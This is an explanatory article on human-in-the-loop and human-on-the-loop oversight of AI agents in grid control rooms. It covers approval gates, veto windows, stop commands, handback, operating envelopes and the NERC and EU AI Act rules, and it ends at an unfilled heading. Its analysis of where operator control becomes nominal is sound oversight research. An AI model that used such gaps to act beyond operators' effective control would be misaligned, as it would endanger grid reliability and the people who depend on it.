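# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI agents in electricity grid control rooms

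## What grid operators decide and where an AI agent can enter

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight are two ways of sharing authority between the operator on shift in an electricity grid control room and an AI agent. The agent is software that uses AI methods to choose actions on the grid, such as opening a switch in a substation or lowering the output of a power station. With a human in the loop, no action the agent chooses takes effect until the operator approves it or carries it out. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without prior approval, while the operator supervises and can stop, reverse or override it.

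The grid here is the high-voltage transmission grid, which carries electricity from large producers to regional networks. A transmission system operator (TSO) runs it, and there is often one per country, such as RTE in France or Energinet in Denmark. TSOs have become interested in AI agents because the work is getting harder. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) describes how this creates unfamiliar power flows that strain parts of the network that used to give no trouble. Few AI tools have reached control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) counts GridOptions among the first. This tool, used at the Dutch TSO TenneT, offers operators a set of plans for relieving congestion over the next 24 hours.

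### A shift in the control room

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical mid-sized control room in the United States, where a shift supervisor, a lead operator and a second operator face a wall-sized diagram of the network. In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (European Commission, 2017) requires a TSO to monitor, among other things, power flows, voltages, frequency (which falls when demand exceeds generation), reserves, generation and load in real time.

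Two computer systems feed the screens. The SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects thousands of measurements from the field every few seconds and carries the operator's commands back to the equipment. The energy management system is a suite of programs that runs on top of SCADA and turns the raw readings into information an operator can reason about. One program, the state estimator, works out the most consistent picture of the grid from readings that may be incomplete or wrong. Another, contingency analysis, uses that picture to compute what would happen if a given line, transformer or generator failed.

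Little of the work is automated. Anderson and colleagues describe operators carrying out most control actions by talking to field crews and other control rooms in "three-way" communication, in which one person gives the order, the other repeats it, and the first confirms the repetition. Some equipment has no remote control at all, so a crew drives out and turns a crank. American operators tend to come from line crews or the reactor rooms of navy ships, and they distrust new tools that are not extremely consistent. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators at RTE, by contrast, as highly trained engineers whose job consists largely of studies and planning. When they sense a problem, even they look for a remedy mostly by hand, using their experience to try solutions one by one in a simulator.

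### The N-1 rule, and one overload from alarm to order

Operators spend much of a shift assessing possible failures. The N-1 rule (N is the full set of grid elements) requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element. To check this, European transmission system operators (TSOs) must run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. North American standards allow up to 30 minutes between runs, though most companies do it every five. For the western half of the continent, a single run may cover more than 9,000 possible failures.

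The results place the grid in one of several legally defined states. Under the European Commission's definitions, a grid in the "normal" state could withstand any failure on the list, with the help of available remedial actions. These actions remove or prevent overloads or voltage problems, for instance by reconfiguring a substation or changing generation. In the "alert" state, the grid is still within its limits, but the available remedial actions would not be enough to handle at least one listed failure. The "emergency" state includes cases where the grid has already exceeded a limit.

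Anderson and colleagues give an example from a synthetic grid used for training. Three parallel lines run between Seattle and Renton. Line 3 is out of service, and lines 1 and 2 each carry about 70% of what they can bear. Nothing is overloaded. But if either line failed, the other would have to carry both loads:

70% + 70% = 140% of its limit.

Its protective relay would disconnect it, the power would crowd onto other lines, and the failures could cascade into a blackout. An experienced operator does this sum in the head, then looks at the contingency analysis display, which gives an overload of 34.8%. The rough estimate was 40%. (The full simulation lets some of the power take other routes, which presumably accounts for the gap.)

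The operator then identifies the cause, thinks of a remedy, and tests it against the present state of the grid and the other failures on the list, because a switch that relieves one line can leave another exposed. Operators first consider remedies that cost nothing, such as switching lines in or out, and then those that cost money, such as increasing generation on the receiving side so that less power has to cross. Cutting off customers is the last resort. The operator submits the plan to the reliability coordinator, a body that oversees several grid companies in a region, and once it agrees, the switching order goes out by SCADA or telephone. For the most severe violations, all of this has to happen within 15 to 30 minutes. Control rooms were thus familiar with approval gates, points at which an action waits for someone's consent, before AI agents were introduced, but people both proposed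 and approved the actions.

The rules sometimes let the operator wait until after a failure to act. European TSOs may let a line run above its permanent rating for a short time after a fault if they have a remedy ready and can carry it out within that time. They may also depart from the N-1 rule during switching sequences and while they prepare a remedy. So the operator often chooses between paying for a preventive action now and keeping a corrective one ready.

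Marot and colleagues give an example of how awkward this choice can be. At 7:00 in the morning, forecasts show two possible incidents in different areas of the grid. The first could occur around 9:00 and has three corrective remedies. The second could occur around 8:30 and has only a preventive remedy, which the operator must start within a couple of minutes or not at all. The second looks urgent, but the forecast may be wrong, and the preventive action may weaken the first area. Waiting until 8:00 might show that the first problem has resolved itself. Marot and colleagues deliberately offer no solution. The example matters for AI agents because it shows that waiting is a serious option, and sometimes the best one.

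### From milliseconds to days

Some decisions must be made too quickly to involve the operator. The encyclopedia entry *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of* points out that protective relays, which detect faults and disconnect equipment, often have to respond within a few milliseconds, too fast for human intervention. Larger automatic schemes work nearly as fast. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) describes one at the Bonneville Power Administration, a grid company in the American Northwest, that monitors around fifty major lines and can disconnect up to 2,700 megawatts of hydropower in less than a second. People choose the settings of such equipment beforehand and study its behaviour afterwards, but nobody is in or on the loop while it acts.

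The next layer is frequency control. According to EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System*, the first automatic response to an imbalance takes 15 to 30 seconds, and the second, which brings frequency back to its nominal value, takes about 200 seconds. A third response follows within 15 minutes, but only if the grid company requests it, and this is where the operator becomes involved.

The National Research Council estimates that an operator needs a few minutes to respond to a relatively familiar event with alarms, and 15 to 30 minutes for a new situation, especially one that may require cutting off customers. The rules allow 15 to 30 minutes for severe violations, so understanding an unfamiliar problem can use up all the available time. Instability that develops within seconds or tens of seconds is too fast for an operator to respond to.

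Planning covers the period beyond the half hour. RTE's operators work with day-ahead studies and with forecasts in five-minute steps over the next few hours. They need these because switching a line is quick, while starting a power station can take hours. Every action therefore has a last time to decide, after which it comes too late to help. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to both alarms and forecasts in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*.

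### Where the agent comes in

An AI agent under human oversight therefore belongs in the slower layers, from a few minutes to a day ahead, where it can take over varying amounts of the search that the Seattle–Renton case required. The agent might only warn operators of problems. For example, Energinet and IBM have worked on a "virtual operator" that, according to *Large-scale Grid Optimization* (2025), is meant to help operators predict when the grid will violate limits such as the N-1 rule. An agent might instead propose remedies and simulate their effects, or send the switching commands itself.

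AI agents are attractive here because they can search a very large set of options quickly. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents a demonstration assistant that recommends changes to the grid's connections in under a second, based on a method first developed for board games. An operator trying remedies by hand in a simulator cannot search as many options.

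Such software does not match how operators think, though. Drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein's research on firefighters, Anderson and colleagues argue that experienced operators recognise a situation, recall one action that fits it, and test that action mentally and then on the computer. They think of another only if the first fails. A ranked list of five plans requires them to compare alternatives instead. Anderson and colleagues expect operators not to use tools that don't support their way of deciding. They also report that few, if any, machine-learning tools for contingency analysis had reached control rooms by 2024, which they blame on the grid's constantly changing layout, because it makes valid training data hard to produce.

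*Vision for the Control Room of the Future*, from the Global Power System Transformation Consortium, which six grid companies founded, sorts operators' work by how hard it is to automate. Following a dispatch signal is easy to automate, procedures such as planned switching are harder, and diagnosing an unfamiliar event and planning a response is hardest. The consortium wants operators to concentrate on this last kind of work while software does the rest. An AI agent for congestion management doesn't fit this division of work, because it is meant to do the diagnosing and planning.

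### The do-nothing test

If the operator does nothing, the agent's action lapses when the human is in the loop and goes ahead when the human is on the loop.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a set-up in which an operator follows the grid in five-minute steps and receives a recommendation, with its predicted effect and the agent's confidence. The operator can accept it, ask for more information or look for another option. The human is in the loop because no switch moves if the operator leaves the recommendation unread, for example during a phone call.

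Now suppose the grid company lets the same agent announce its plan and start switching after five minutes unless the operator objects. The human is now on the loop, with a five-minute veto window. The screen may look almost identical, with the same plan and the same two buttons, but if the phone call keeps the operator from objecting in time, the agent starts switching.

The Nordic countries provide a real example, though it involves ordinary automation rather than an AI agent. Operators there have mostly activated one kind of balancing reserve by telephone, so the reserve stayed idle unless someone called. Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, describes the change to a system that can activate the reserve when the grid needs it, without waiting for an operator to act. This arrangement is human-on-the-loop as long as the operator can still intervene.

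The test is whether the agent acts, not whether the grid is safe. If the operator doesn't respond in the Seattle–Renton case, human-in-the-loop oversight leaves the second line exposed to an overload, while human-on-the-loop oversight lets through a switching plan that may be wrong. Neither default is safer in general. Researchers have also defined much finer scales of autonomy, with levels between these two and beyond them.

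Both terms came to the grid from other fields. Engineers had the idea of being "on" the loop before the phrase existed. Thomas Sheridan of MIT used "supervisory control" for work in which people intermittently program a computer and receive information from it while the computer runs the control loop. Military writers popularized the contrast between the two terms. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) reported that under the US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), people would monitor drones more and decide less, but could still override them. Colonel Brandon Baker, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, wanted to move the pilot from controlling one aircraft to being "on the loop" over a fleet of small ones. He still reserved decisions about airstrikes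 for a human, so an operator can be on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing. A grid company could divide authority in the same way, for instance by letting an agent make routine voltage adjustments under supervision but requiring an operator's approval for line switching.

### Effective control

Neither arrangement guarantees that the operator is in charge in any useful sense. People can approve a plan that they do not understand, or hold a veto that they have no time to use. The yardstick for all the evidence that follows is therefore effective control, a working definition with four conditions:

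- The operator knows the state of the grid.
- The operator has the time and the information to judge the agent's action.
- The operator can change the outcome.
- The operator can take over the task.

On the Seattle–Renton lines, the operator would have to know that line 3 is out. To judge the agent's plan, the operator would have to check how the proposed switching affects the other contingencies while there is still time to act. To change the outcome, the operator would need a command that still works and another remedy that is still available. If the agent stopped, the operator would have to find a remedy without it.

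To know the state of the grid, operators also need to know whether their tools are working correctly. *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a guideline from NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, recommends that certain operators monitor their contingency analysis and alarm software along with the frequency and the generators. European law goes further by placing a transmission system operator in the emergency state if it loses critical monitoring, control or analysis tools for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is working normally.

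Three terms from human-factors research describe how these conditions hold or fail. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. An operator has all three parts when they see two lines at 70% of capacity, understand that the lines share one load, and foresee that if one line fails, the other will be at 140%.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, can impair the operator's judgement of the agent's action. An approval gate gives no protection if the operator approves everything. Marot and colleagues have a closely related concern, that persuasive recommendations could lead control room staff to rely too heavily on an assistant and gradually lose their expertise.

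The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching automation instead of doing a task take over more slowly or less well. The Global Power System Transformation Consortium expects this to become a reliability risk as operators spend longer periods observing without acting, since nobody can stay hyper-vigilant for a whole shift. The agent is also likely to hand tasks back to the operator at a bad moment, because the cases it gives up on will tend to be hard. Marot and colleagues conclude from earlier research on automation that operators with an assistant need more skill than they had before and must keep solving problems by hand to maintain it.

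## How authority is divided between operator and agent

The do-nothing test covers only the moment just before an action takes effect. By then the operator may already have lost a good deal of authority. If an agent picks which of 9,000 possible failures to show the operator, it influences what the operator will approve later. Theories of automation therefore divide the work into parts and treat each one separately.

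### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the power lines between Seattle and Renton, the stages are reading the load on each line, working out what would happen if one failed, choosing a remedy, and sending the switching order.

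Control rooms long ago automated much of the work of acquiring and analysing information, using SCADA and contingency analysis, but operators still do most of the deciding and acting. An AI agent for congestion therefore mainly automates more of the deciding, and the grid company chooses separately how much of the acting to automate. It could install highly capable search software and still have operators telephone every order to the substation.

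Parasuraman and colleagues described degrees of automation with a ten-level scale based on 1978 work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers the full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. At level 7 it always tells the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

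Human-in-the-loop oversight ends at level 5, and human-on-the-loop oversight begins at level 6. Levels 8 to 10 hardly qualify as human-on-the-loop, because operators cannot supervise actions they do not know about.

The model's primary criteria for how far to automate each stage are the effects on operators' workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary criteria. So a very accurate agent could still be a poor choice for the deciding stage if it leaves operators unable to make decisions without it.

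Jamieson and Skraaning, answering a critique by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match real life. Anderson and colleagues' account of grid operators gives one reason to expect this. If an experienced operator recognises a situation and recalls a remedy along with it, analysing and deciding happen more or less together. The stages are still useful for recording which jobs the software does, but less useful for predicting how well the operator will do the rest.

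### Modes for the control room

Organisations that deal with grids use coarser categories. NERC distinguishes three modes of operation for AI: decision support, co-pilot and active control. AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity, railway and air traffic control, also has three, which CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* presents as levels at which human control and automation coexist. The project's paper *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* defines them using the stages of automation. The two sets correspond roughly as follows.

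| | AI-assisted full human control | Joint decision-making | Full AI-based control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring and analysing information | Mostly the agent | Both | The agent |
| Deciding | The operator, possibly from the agent's proposals | Both | The agent, within a task that the operator sets |
| Acting | The operator | Both, or the operator on the agent's advice | The agent, with the operator taking over after a fault |
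| Nearest NERC mode | Decision support | Co-pilot | Active control |

AI-assisted full human control is a form of human-in-the-loop oversight. The agent may point out a problem and suggest several good courses of action, but the operator carries out the action.

Joint decision-making is harder to classify because it can involve either kind of oversight. Operator and agent can each observe, decide and act independently, so the operator is on the loop for whatever the agent does by itself. But in one form of this mode, the agent gives specific advice that the operator accepts, rejects or modifies, which is human-in-the-loop. The term "co-pilot" is just as ambiguous, because a co-pilot may advise or fly the aircraft, so a grid company that buys one still has to find out what the software does if no operator responds.

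When the operator and the agent can both act, each needs to know who is doing what, when and how. Otherwise the operator might open a line that the agent's next step relies on, and they would end up undoing each other's work.

In full AI-based control, the operator directs and combines "autonomous primitives" to accomplish a task. These are simple functions that an operator can understand without following their inner workings. One might keep the voltage at a substation between two limits, for example. Ideally, the operator never has to intervene inside these functions. The operator approves the task but not each switching action, so the arrangement is human-on-the-loop. Politecnico di Milano, one of the project's partners, lists this mode as "trustworthy (human certified)" control. Part of the human judgement presumably happens earlier, when somebody certifies the functions for use.

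The framework's researchers say that no "one-size-fits-all" division of tasks exists, and that each industry and operational scenario needs its own. GridOptions works only in the AI-assisted mode, and the researchers want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone explores the other modes. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) takes a similar sequence from the European aviation regulator EASA, from assistance to collaboration to advanced automation. Koster argues that skipping steps isn't feasible, partly because higher automation needs extensive operating data.

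However, operators in the assisted mode choose which plans to carry out, so the data contains few outcomes of the plans they reject. An agent with more authority might carry out those same plans.

### What fixes authority in practice

A mode sets only the general division of authority between operator and agent. The operator's ability to affect a particular action depends on more specific mechanisms, and small details in their design matter a lot.

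Mussi and colleagues call the approval gate in air traffic control "management by consent". Their example is an AI system that redraws the boundaries between airspace sectors once a supervisor agrees. On a grid, consent might cover one switch, a sequence of switches or a conditional plan for the whole afternoon. Approving more steps at once means fewer interruptions for the operator, but the later steps will take effect under grid conditions that nobody has seen yet. A sensible gate therefore requires the agent to ask again if the forecast changes by more than a set amount after the operator agrees.

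Operators may have less time to veto an action than the stated window suggests. If the clock starts when the agent finishes its calculation, and the message then waits three minutes behind other alarms, a five-minute window gives the operator two minutes. The operator also needs to know whether a veto cancels the action for good or whether the agent can propose nearly the same plan a minute later.

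An operator can also reverse some of an agent's actions after the veto window has closed. In the fully automated case of Mussi and colleagues' air traffic example, human oversight consists only of revising what the system has already done. Reversal works for some switching actions on a grid, though the equipment may need a cooldown time before it can switch again. It helps little once a bad action has set off a cascade.

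An operating envelope limits the agent to certain places, action types and grid states. A grid company might let it switch lines at six named substations, only in the normal state, and only if a fresh contingency analysis shows no new violation. The design methods that Mussi and colleagues favour start with the work environment, where physical laws and the system's purposes define a safe envelope for any action, whoever takes it. Designers then add the limits of the particular people and machines. An agent's envelope should therefore be smaller than the grid's, because the agent has its own weaknesses.

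A bad rescheduling decision on a railway can delay trains, but it can't create a safety-critical situation, because the signalling works independently of the people and software that reschedule. Grids have no equally good safeguard. Protective relays also work independently of the agent, but a relay that disconnects an overloaded line can start a cascading failure.

A stop command can mean several things. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, describes a human on the loop who can monitor, interrupt, override or reclaim control. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by the mental effort they require. The easiest is a pause, in which the person only monitors and decides when to resume, as when one warehouse order is delayed until a storm has passed. Temporary takeover requires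 slightly more effort, as when the driver of an autonomous car steers past a construction site. By analogy, a grid operator might pause the agent at one substation while a crew works there, or switch the substation by hand until the crew has left.

Stopping a grid agent halfway is riskier than delaying an order. Freezing a switching sequence partway can leave the substation in a configuration that was meant to be temporary. The designer has to decide whether "stop" means freeze, finish the sequence or return to the last configuration that passed the checks, and the operator has to know which before pressing the button.

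A fault or missing data may trigger handback, the return of a task to the operator. After a fault, the AI4REALNET framework requires a fallback to lower levels of automation, where the operator can control the finest details. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project is working on an assistant that alerts the operator when data limitations prevent full autonomy.

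An alert alone does not prepare an operator to take over from an agent. As *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on air traffic control, points out, a person who takes over in a stressful situation has to understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it. This can take longer than doing the whole job without automation. If an agent has switched two substations before handing back control, the operator faces an unfamiliar grid configuration as well as an unsolved problem. A good handback would therefore list the actions taken, those still under way and the remedies still available. Some researchers are trying to make agents alert the operator earlier, while there is still time to act.

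Finally, whoever chooses the agent's settings also has authority over its decisions. In a highly automated railway system that Mussi and colleagues describe, supervisors review performance and adjust the priorities between trains, the delay thresholds and the rescheduling algorithms. They influence every decision this way without approving each one. The equivalent settings on a grid would include the loading at which the agent begins to act, the weight it gives to cost against risk, and the length of the veto window. An engineer who shortens that window from five minutes to two takes authority away from the operator, even though nothing changes on the operator's screen.

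For this reason, permission to change settings needs as much care as permission to switch. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), which proposes AI agents for grid studies at TSOs, lists role-based access control as a design requirement, so that the available tools depend on the user's role. It also requires auditable records and expert validation in critical contexts. Existing rules name a lead operator in advance, for instance by region, and the operator who holds the veto must likewise be named in advance for cases where an agent's action crosses from one operator's region into another's.

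### Real time, intraday and day-ahead

The right division of authority may also change as a problem gets closer. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how far they could trust the forecast. Operators have plenty of time a day ahead, when the weather may still turn out differently, but little time to deal with a problem once it is clear in real time.

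Koster and colleagues then designed a pattern of cooperation for each timeframe.

| | Real time | Intraday | Day-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Aim | One plan, fast | A staggered set of plans | Families of plans for diverging forecasts |
| Operator's tasks | Constrain and guide the search, implement | Set priorities, develop and evaluate plans, implement | Identify patterns and trends in congestion |
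| Agent's task | Fast optimisation | Conditional optimisation | Probabilistic optimisation |

In the real-time pattern, the agent detects an unplanned outage and a severe violation of the safety limits, and signals that the matter is urgent. The operator looks at remedies from earlier N-1 studies and wants a quick check against the loss of a second element (N-2), so the operator limits the search to one region and less than five minutes. The agent returns results with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses a plan.

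During the day, the operator and agent develop the plan in steps. The operator notices that one substation configuration appears in most of the effective plans, holds it fixed, and has the agent search for a second substation to reconfigure. If some congestion remains, the operator holds both fixed and runs the search again. This produces a set of actions to add one at a time as grid conditions worsen. The agent then repeats the study on updated forecasts and alerts the operator if the plan becomes less effective.

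The agent shows four forecasts for the day ahead, which differ in where congestion occurs and how severe it is. The operator picks two that diverge, gets strategies for each, and has the agent test each strategy against the other forecast. The result is a staggered plan that works for both forecasts. The operator then decides to wait because there is still time.

The agent has no authority to switch anything in any of these patterns. All of them are human-in-the-loop, but they differ in the kind of thinking the operator does. A day ahead, the operator decides what the problem is; intraday, they weigh cost against risk; and with minutes left, they narrow the search and pick a plan.

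Koster discusses a framework that assigns tasks by complexity, urgency and the capabilities of human and machine. Under it, software might lead on routine or time-critical computations while people keep novel or ambiguous situations. This division is hard to apply to the real-time pattern, because an overload after an unplanned outage can be both urgent and novel. The 2026 design deals with this by having the agent compute while the operator sets the limits and makes the choice. That seems reasonable, but so far it is a proposal based on two sessions at one company, and each pattern follows one congestion problem from start to finish, whereas operators sometimes face several problems at once.

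### Three overloads in 20 minutes

An illustrative example shows why this matters. Suppose an overload must be gone within 20 minutes, and the remedy takes 6 minutes to carry out. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the action's lead time:

20 − 6 = minute 14.

The agent needs 1 minute to produce a plan, which leaves 13 minutes for review. If a careful review takes 6 minutes, one operator can handle the review comfortably.

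Suppose a storm causes three such overloads at once, A, B and C, in separate parts of the grid. The agent delivers all three plans after 1 minute, and the actions can run at the same time, but the operator must review the plans one by one.

| Overload | Review ends | With an approval gate | With a veto window that closes at minute 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minute 7 | Action ends at minute 13 | Goes ahead after a full review |
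| B | Minute 13 | Action ends at minute 19 | Goes ahead after a full review |
| C | Minute 19 | Action would end at minute 25, five minutes late | Goes ahead without a proper review |

Under approval, the operator keeps authority over every action, but overload C goes unaddressed. Under veto, the agent responds to overload C, but the operator has at most one minute to review the plan. The operator lacks effective control over C in both cases because there is too little time to judge the action.

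A faster agent wouldn't help, because even if it delivered the plans instantly, the operator would have 14 minutes, enough for only two reviews. If remote control cut switching from 6 minutes to 1, the operator could decide as late as minute 19, just in time to finish the third review. A second operator could take C straight away and finish by minute 7. Cutting each review to 4 minutes and 20 seconds would also fit all three in, but the operator would have to leave something out of each check.

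The calculation also understates the operator's difficulty because it assumes that every plan is good. A rejection is useful only if it leaves time for another remedy, and if the operator rejects the plan for B at minute 13, only one minute remains to find one.

Handback looks even worse. If the agent gives up on C at minute 1 and returns it to the operator, the operator has 13 minutes, even after dropping A and B. The National Research Council estimates 15 to 30 minutes for a new situation, so the operator may be too late even though the agent reported its failure as early as it could.

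### Does approval always give more control?

An operator who must approve an agent's plan before it is carried out can stop a bad one. Mussi and colleagues assessed possible uses of AI against a European checklist for trustworthy AI and concluded that a human-in-the-loop design is "essential to prevent critical failures". They also object to passive supervision, arguing that operators' vigilance and skills fade.

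This second argument supports giving the operator an active role, which an approval gate doesn't necessarily do. An operator who clicks "accept" forty times a shift may be as passive as one who only watches. Mussi and colleagues suggest that the operator act as a "director" who gives instructions to one or more agents, though they leave open how far adequate human oversight is feasible at all. An operator can direct a search by setting its region, time limit and priorities, and this could be combined with an approval gate or a veto window.

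Overload C shows the limit of the first argument, because approval gives the operator control over what the agent does but not over what happens when nobody acts. Approval may also be a weaker check when the operator is busiest. Koster cites research in which people under severe time pressure relied more heavily on an AI system's suggestions, while people with more time weighed them against their own judgement.

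So is it better to let the plan for C go ahead or to let it lapse? A rough calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Let L be the cost of leaving the overload unanswered and W the cost of carrying out a wrong plan, and suppose that a right plan costs nothing. If the agent is wrong with probability p, letting the unreviewed plan go ahead has an expected cost of pW, and letting it lapse costs L. Going ahead is cheaper when

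p < L / W.

If a wrong plan merely fails to help, it does no more harm than leaving the overload alone, so going ahead is never the worse choice. If a wrong plan could black out a city and the overload would at worst take out one line, the wrong plan might do a hundred times as much harm, and the agent would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time to justify going ahead. The relevant error rate is the one for busy, stormy evenings with three overloads at once, because an average over quiet days could be far too low.

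The choice between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight should therefore depend on the task and the time available, because requiring approval does not always give the operator more control. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* recommends human-on-the-loop oversight for a stable system in which a person must still be able to take over if the AI misreads a physical anomaly. For large-scale failures and cyber-warfare, it recommends that people make the strategic trade-offs, since these require political, legal and ethical accountability.

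Human judgement matters most during a large-scale failure, but that is also when operators have the least time per decision. The high stakes favour requiring the operator's approval before the agent acts, while the lack of time favours letting the agent act unless the operator vetoes it. Switching between these arrangements during an emergency would add another problem, because the operator would have to remember which of the agent's plans need approval and which will proceed without it.

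Having the operator judge remedies earlier would partly solve this problem. European TSOs may already accept a short overload after a fault if they have a remedy ready. An operator could likewise review the agent's remedies for likely failures the day before, when there is time for a six-minute review, and approve them for a defined range of grid conditions. During the storm, the agent could carry out those remedies under a veto window, but anything outside the range would still need approval. If someone had foreseen overload C, the operator would have reviewed the plan for it before it occurred.

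## What rules require of the human operator

Before a grid company lets an agent carry out remedies under a veto window, it has to check whether the law allows this. As of December 2026, neither the North American reliability standards nor the European rules that already apply to grids expressly require an operator to approve each action an AI agent takes. They regulate who may work in the control room and what the company must achieve. Most of the explicit statements about AI come from official advice that isn't legally binding, or from a European law whose main duties for grid software don't apply until December 2027.

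### North American standards

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards bind grid companies once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards. TOP-001, a standard on transmission operations, requires a grid company to keep its part of the network reliable by acting itself or issuing operating instructions to others. IRO-001 places a similar duty on the reliability coordinator for its wider region. Anyone who receives an operating instruction must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

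NERC's personnel (PER) standards cover staffing and training. PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate, and PER-005 requires training in the particular tasks of each control room. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as "an individual" at a control center who operates the grid or directs its operation in real time. A company therefore couldn't replace its last human operator with an AI agent.

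The standards don't specify how many of the actions a certified operator must take. Human-in-the-loop oversight fits them easily, since the operator still makes each decision. They don't rule out human-on-the-loop oversight either, and grid companies already use automatic schemes that act without anyone's approval.

The definition of an operating instruction as a command by "operating personnel" could limit an agent that acts alone. The agent could presumably switch the company's own lines, such as those between Seattle and Renton, because that would be the company's own action. But if it messaged another company's power station to raise output, the message might not count as an operating instruction, and it would be unclear whether the station had to comply. On this reading, a human operator would have to order the extra generation.

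TOP-001 also requires companies to let their operators approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and assessment tools. If an agent counts as such a tool, the operator on shift could refuse a software update during a storm.

CIP-004, a NERC security standard, requires background checks and training for people with access to the computers that run the grid. Some people in the industry have suggested treating AI agents as if they had passed those checks. A commentator on Energy Central, a power industry website, strongly opposes this, arguing that nobody can definitively audit a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) or be sure a fault in one has been fixed. The commentator concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid, but accepts other uses of AI in power operations. This is one practitioner's opinion and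 goes well beyond what the standards require.

### What NERC and the equipment suppliers advise

NERC's advice is more explicit. Its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations calls for the operator to have the final input and warns against a human-in-the-loop "in name only". The paper is not binding, and it leaves room for interpretation. An approval gate gives the operator the final input, but a veto window may do so in name only when the operator has no time to judge the plan, as with overload C in the storm example.

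*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) rejects autonomous control by generative AI wherever a failure would have serious consequences, because such a model can respond differently to the same input. It would still allow a human "command broker" to use the model's output, provided that this person makes the final decision. The briefing comes from a working group convened by the International Society of Automation, whose participants included NERC and the equipment suppliers Hitachi and Schneider Electric, but it is not an official position of the society.

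The group is more comfortable with machine learning that is deterministic, where the same input always produces the same output. This helps with testing, but a deterministic agent that misjudges an unfamiliar substation configuration will misjudge it every time.

The briefing also describes an older remedy from control systems where failure could be catastrophic. Engineers could not fully test a complex digital device, so they enclosed it in a simpler logic device that they could test fully. A grid company could enforce an operating envelope in much the same way, with a short program that blocks any command to a substation outside the approved set, whatever the agent computes and even if the operator is on the phone.

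The suppliers would restrict AI that affects the work of reliability coordinators or of the organisations that balance supply and demand. For AI in transmission, they ask only that companies assess whether it is suitable. The same AI agent for managing congestion could therefore face a stricter test at a reliability coordinator than at a grid company.

### European grid law and Article 14

The EU's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation is binding law despite its name. It requires TSOs to train and certify the employees in charge of real-time operation, and nobody without a certificate may work unsupervised in the control room. It assigns operational duties to the TSO and, like the NERC standards, does not specify how much of the work software may do.

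Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples on the right apply them to a control room.

| What Article 14 requires people to be able to do | A possible case on the grid |
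|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | Know that nobody tested the agent with line 3 out of service |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Check a plan properly after forty good ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Recognise that "90%" is the agent's confidence and not the load on a line |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reject a plan, or switch a substation back |
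| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt a switching sequence without leaving the substation half reconfigured |

Article 14 permits both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. It lists powers to override, reverse or stop an agent, which operators can use after the agent has begun to act, so the list doesn't imply that operators must approve each action first. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, the article does generally require at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It sets no such requirement for electricity, which supports this reading.

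The list has two gaps compared with the four conditions for effective control. It doesn't set a minimum time for judging an action, though a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective when the operator has one minute to review a six-minute plan. It also doesn't require the operator to be able to do the task without the agent, so an operator might be able to stop the agent at any moment but not know how to clear the overload.

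Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A TSO that names an operator as overseer but leaves every setting to the engineering department might have trouble showing that the operator has the necessary authority.

### When grid software counts as high-risk

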